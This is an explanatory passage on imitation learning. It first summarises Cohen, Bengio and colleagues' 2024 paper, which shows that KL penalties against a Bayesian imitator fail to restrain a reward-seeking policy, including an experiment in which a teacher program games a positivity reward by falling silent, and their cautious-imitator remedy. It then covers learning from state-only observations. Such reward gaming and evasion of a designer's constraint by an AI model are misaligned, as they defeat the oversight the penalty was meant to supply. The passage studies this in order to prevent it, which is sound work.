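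A designer who wants better-than-expert performance might train a program to seek reward but penalise it for straying too far from an imitator. Developers of language models commonly do this, using the KL divergence as the penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unreliable if the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian one, which averages over all its candidate experts.

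One problem is that a good Bayesian imitator must allow for actions it has never seen the expert take. Suppose the expert would never prescribe a certain dangerous drug, but the imitator gives this action a probability of 0.1% because it is uncertain. A program that also prescribes the drug 0.1% of the time then incurs no penalty.

New situations make this worse. For every candidate expert, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then does whatever earns the most reward, so no data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second candidate's program is only slightly longer than the first's. If the difference is 30 bits, the imitator has to give the second candidate about a billionth of the first one's weight. The reward-seeking program can then switch to the second candidate's behaviour for a one-time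 penalty of about 21 units (using natural logarithms), however long it continues that behaviour. More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's lines, and their program wrote the teacher's. The program earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it could depart from Mixtral's own behaviour only up to a total penalty of 10 or 20 units. With the 20-unit limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came at the start, and continued silence added little. Silences were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same limit.

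GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and rated Mixtral's original teaching above the 20-unit program's 88.7% of the time, and above the 10-unit program's 84.7% of the time. Ten units should let a program adopt a behaviour found in roughly one in 22,000 conversations, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers who repeatedly say nothing are even that common among the real conversations in the training data. The experiment shows a program using up its allowance on a simple behaviour that no real teacher would choose. It does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning reward.

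Their proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator that takes the minimum over its top policies. While the true policy is among these, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. With π for the reward-seeking program's policy,

KL( π ‖ cautious imitator ) ≥ KL( π ‖ expert )

Any program that stays within its penalty limit for the cautious imitator would therefore also stay within it for the real expert. If the expert would never do something and all the top policies rule it out, the penalty for doing it is infinite.

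This remedy shares the cautious imitator's weaknesses. The program must sometimes ask for help, and the penalty may keep it from finding good strategies that no human would try. Nobody knows how to compute a close approximation for a large model either. Cohen and colleagues consider a group of models that check one another a possible step, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

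### Learning without seeing the actions

Some records don't include the expert's actions, only their effects, as when a learner watches a video of someone driving. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) calls learning from such records imitation learning from observation. The learner has to infer each action from the change it caused, which requires a model of the world, so it loses the main advantage of cloning.

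Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences*, developed a method for imitating experts with memory. The policy can depend on every state so far, but the method assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. They argue that this assumption loses no generality because a richer state can make any world Markov, though applying the method to a non-Markovian world still requires finding such a state.

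To infer an action, the learner combines two probabilities:

P(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ₊₁) ∝ π(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

An action is plausible if the current policy would choose it and it would lead to the observed next state. The learner samples actions from its policy, weights each by how likely it is to lead to that state, and adjusts the policy towards the actions with high weights. It also acts in the world occasionally to improve its model of what actions do. Without this, it could learn a false model that fits its wrong guesses about the actions.

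The main example from Qin and colleagues is a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed and has to follow a smooth cubic curve. The learner can't tell from the present position how the path is bending, so it needs earlier positions. A cubic has four coefficients, so four exact positions are enough to determine the rest of the path. They also tested the method on simulated robots, where it was competitive with existing methods, including some that had access to the actions. But when they used the learned model to reach a goal, it copied parts of a demonstration that the goal didn't require, a behavior called "over-imitation".

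Qin and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted policy is optimal for a particular reward that depends on the history. But they build this reward from the policy itself, as the logarithm of the probability that the policy leads to the next state. Like the rewards over histories that fit any behaviour, it gives no evidence of what the expert wanted beyond what the expert did.
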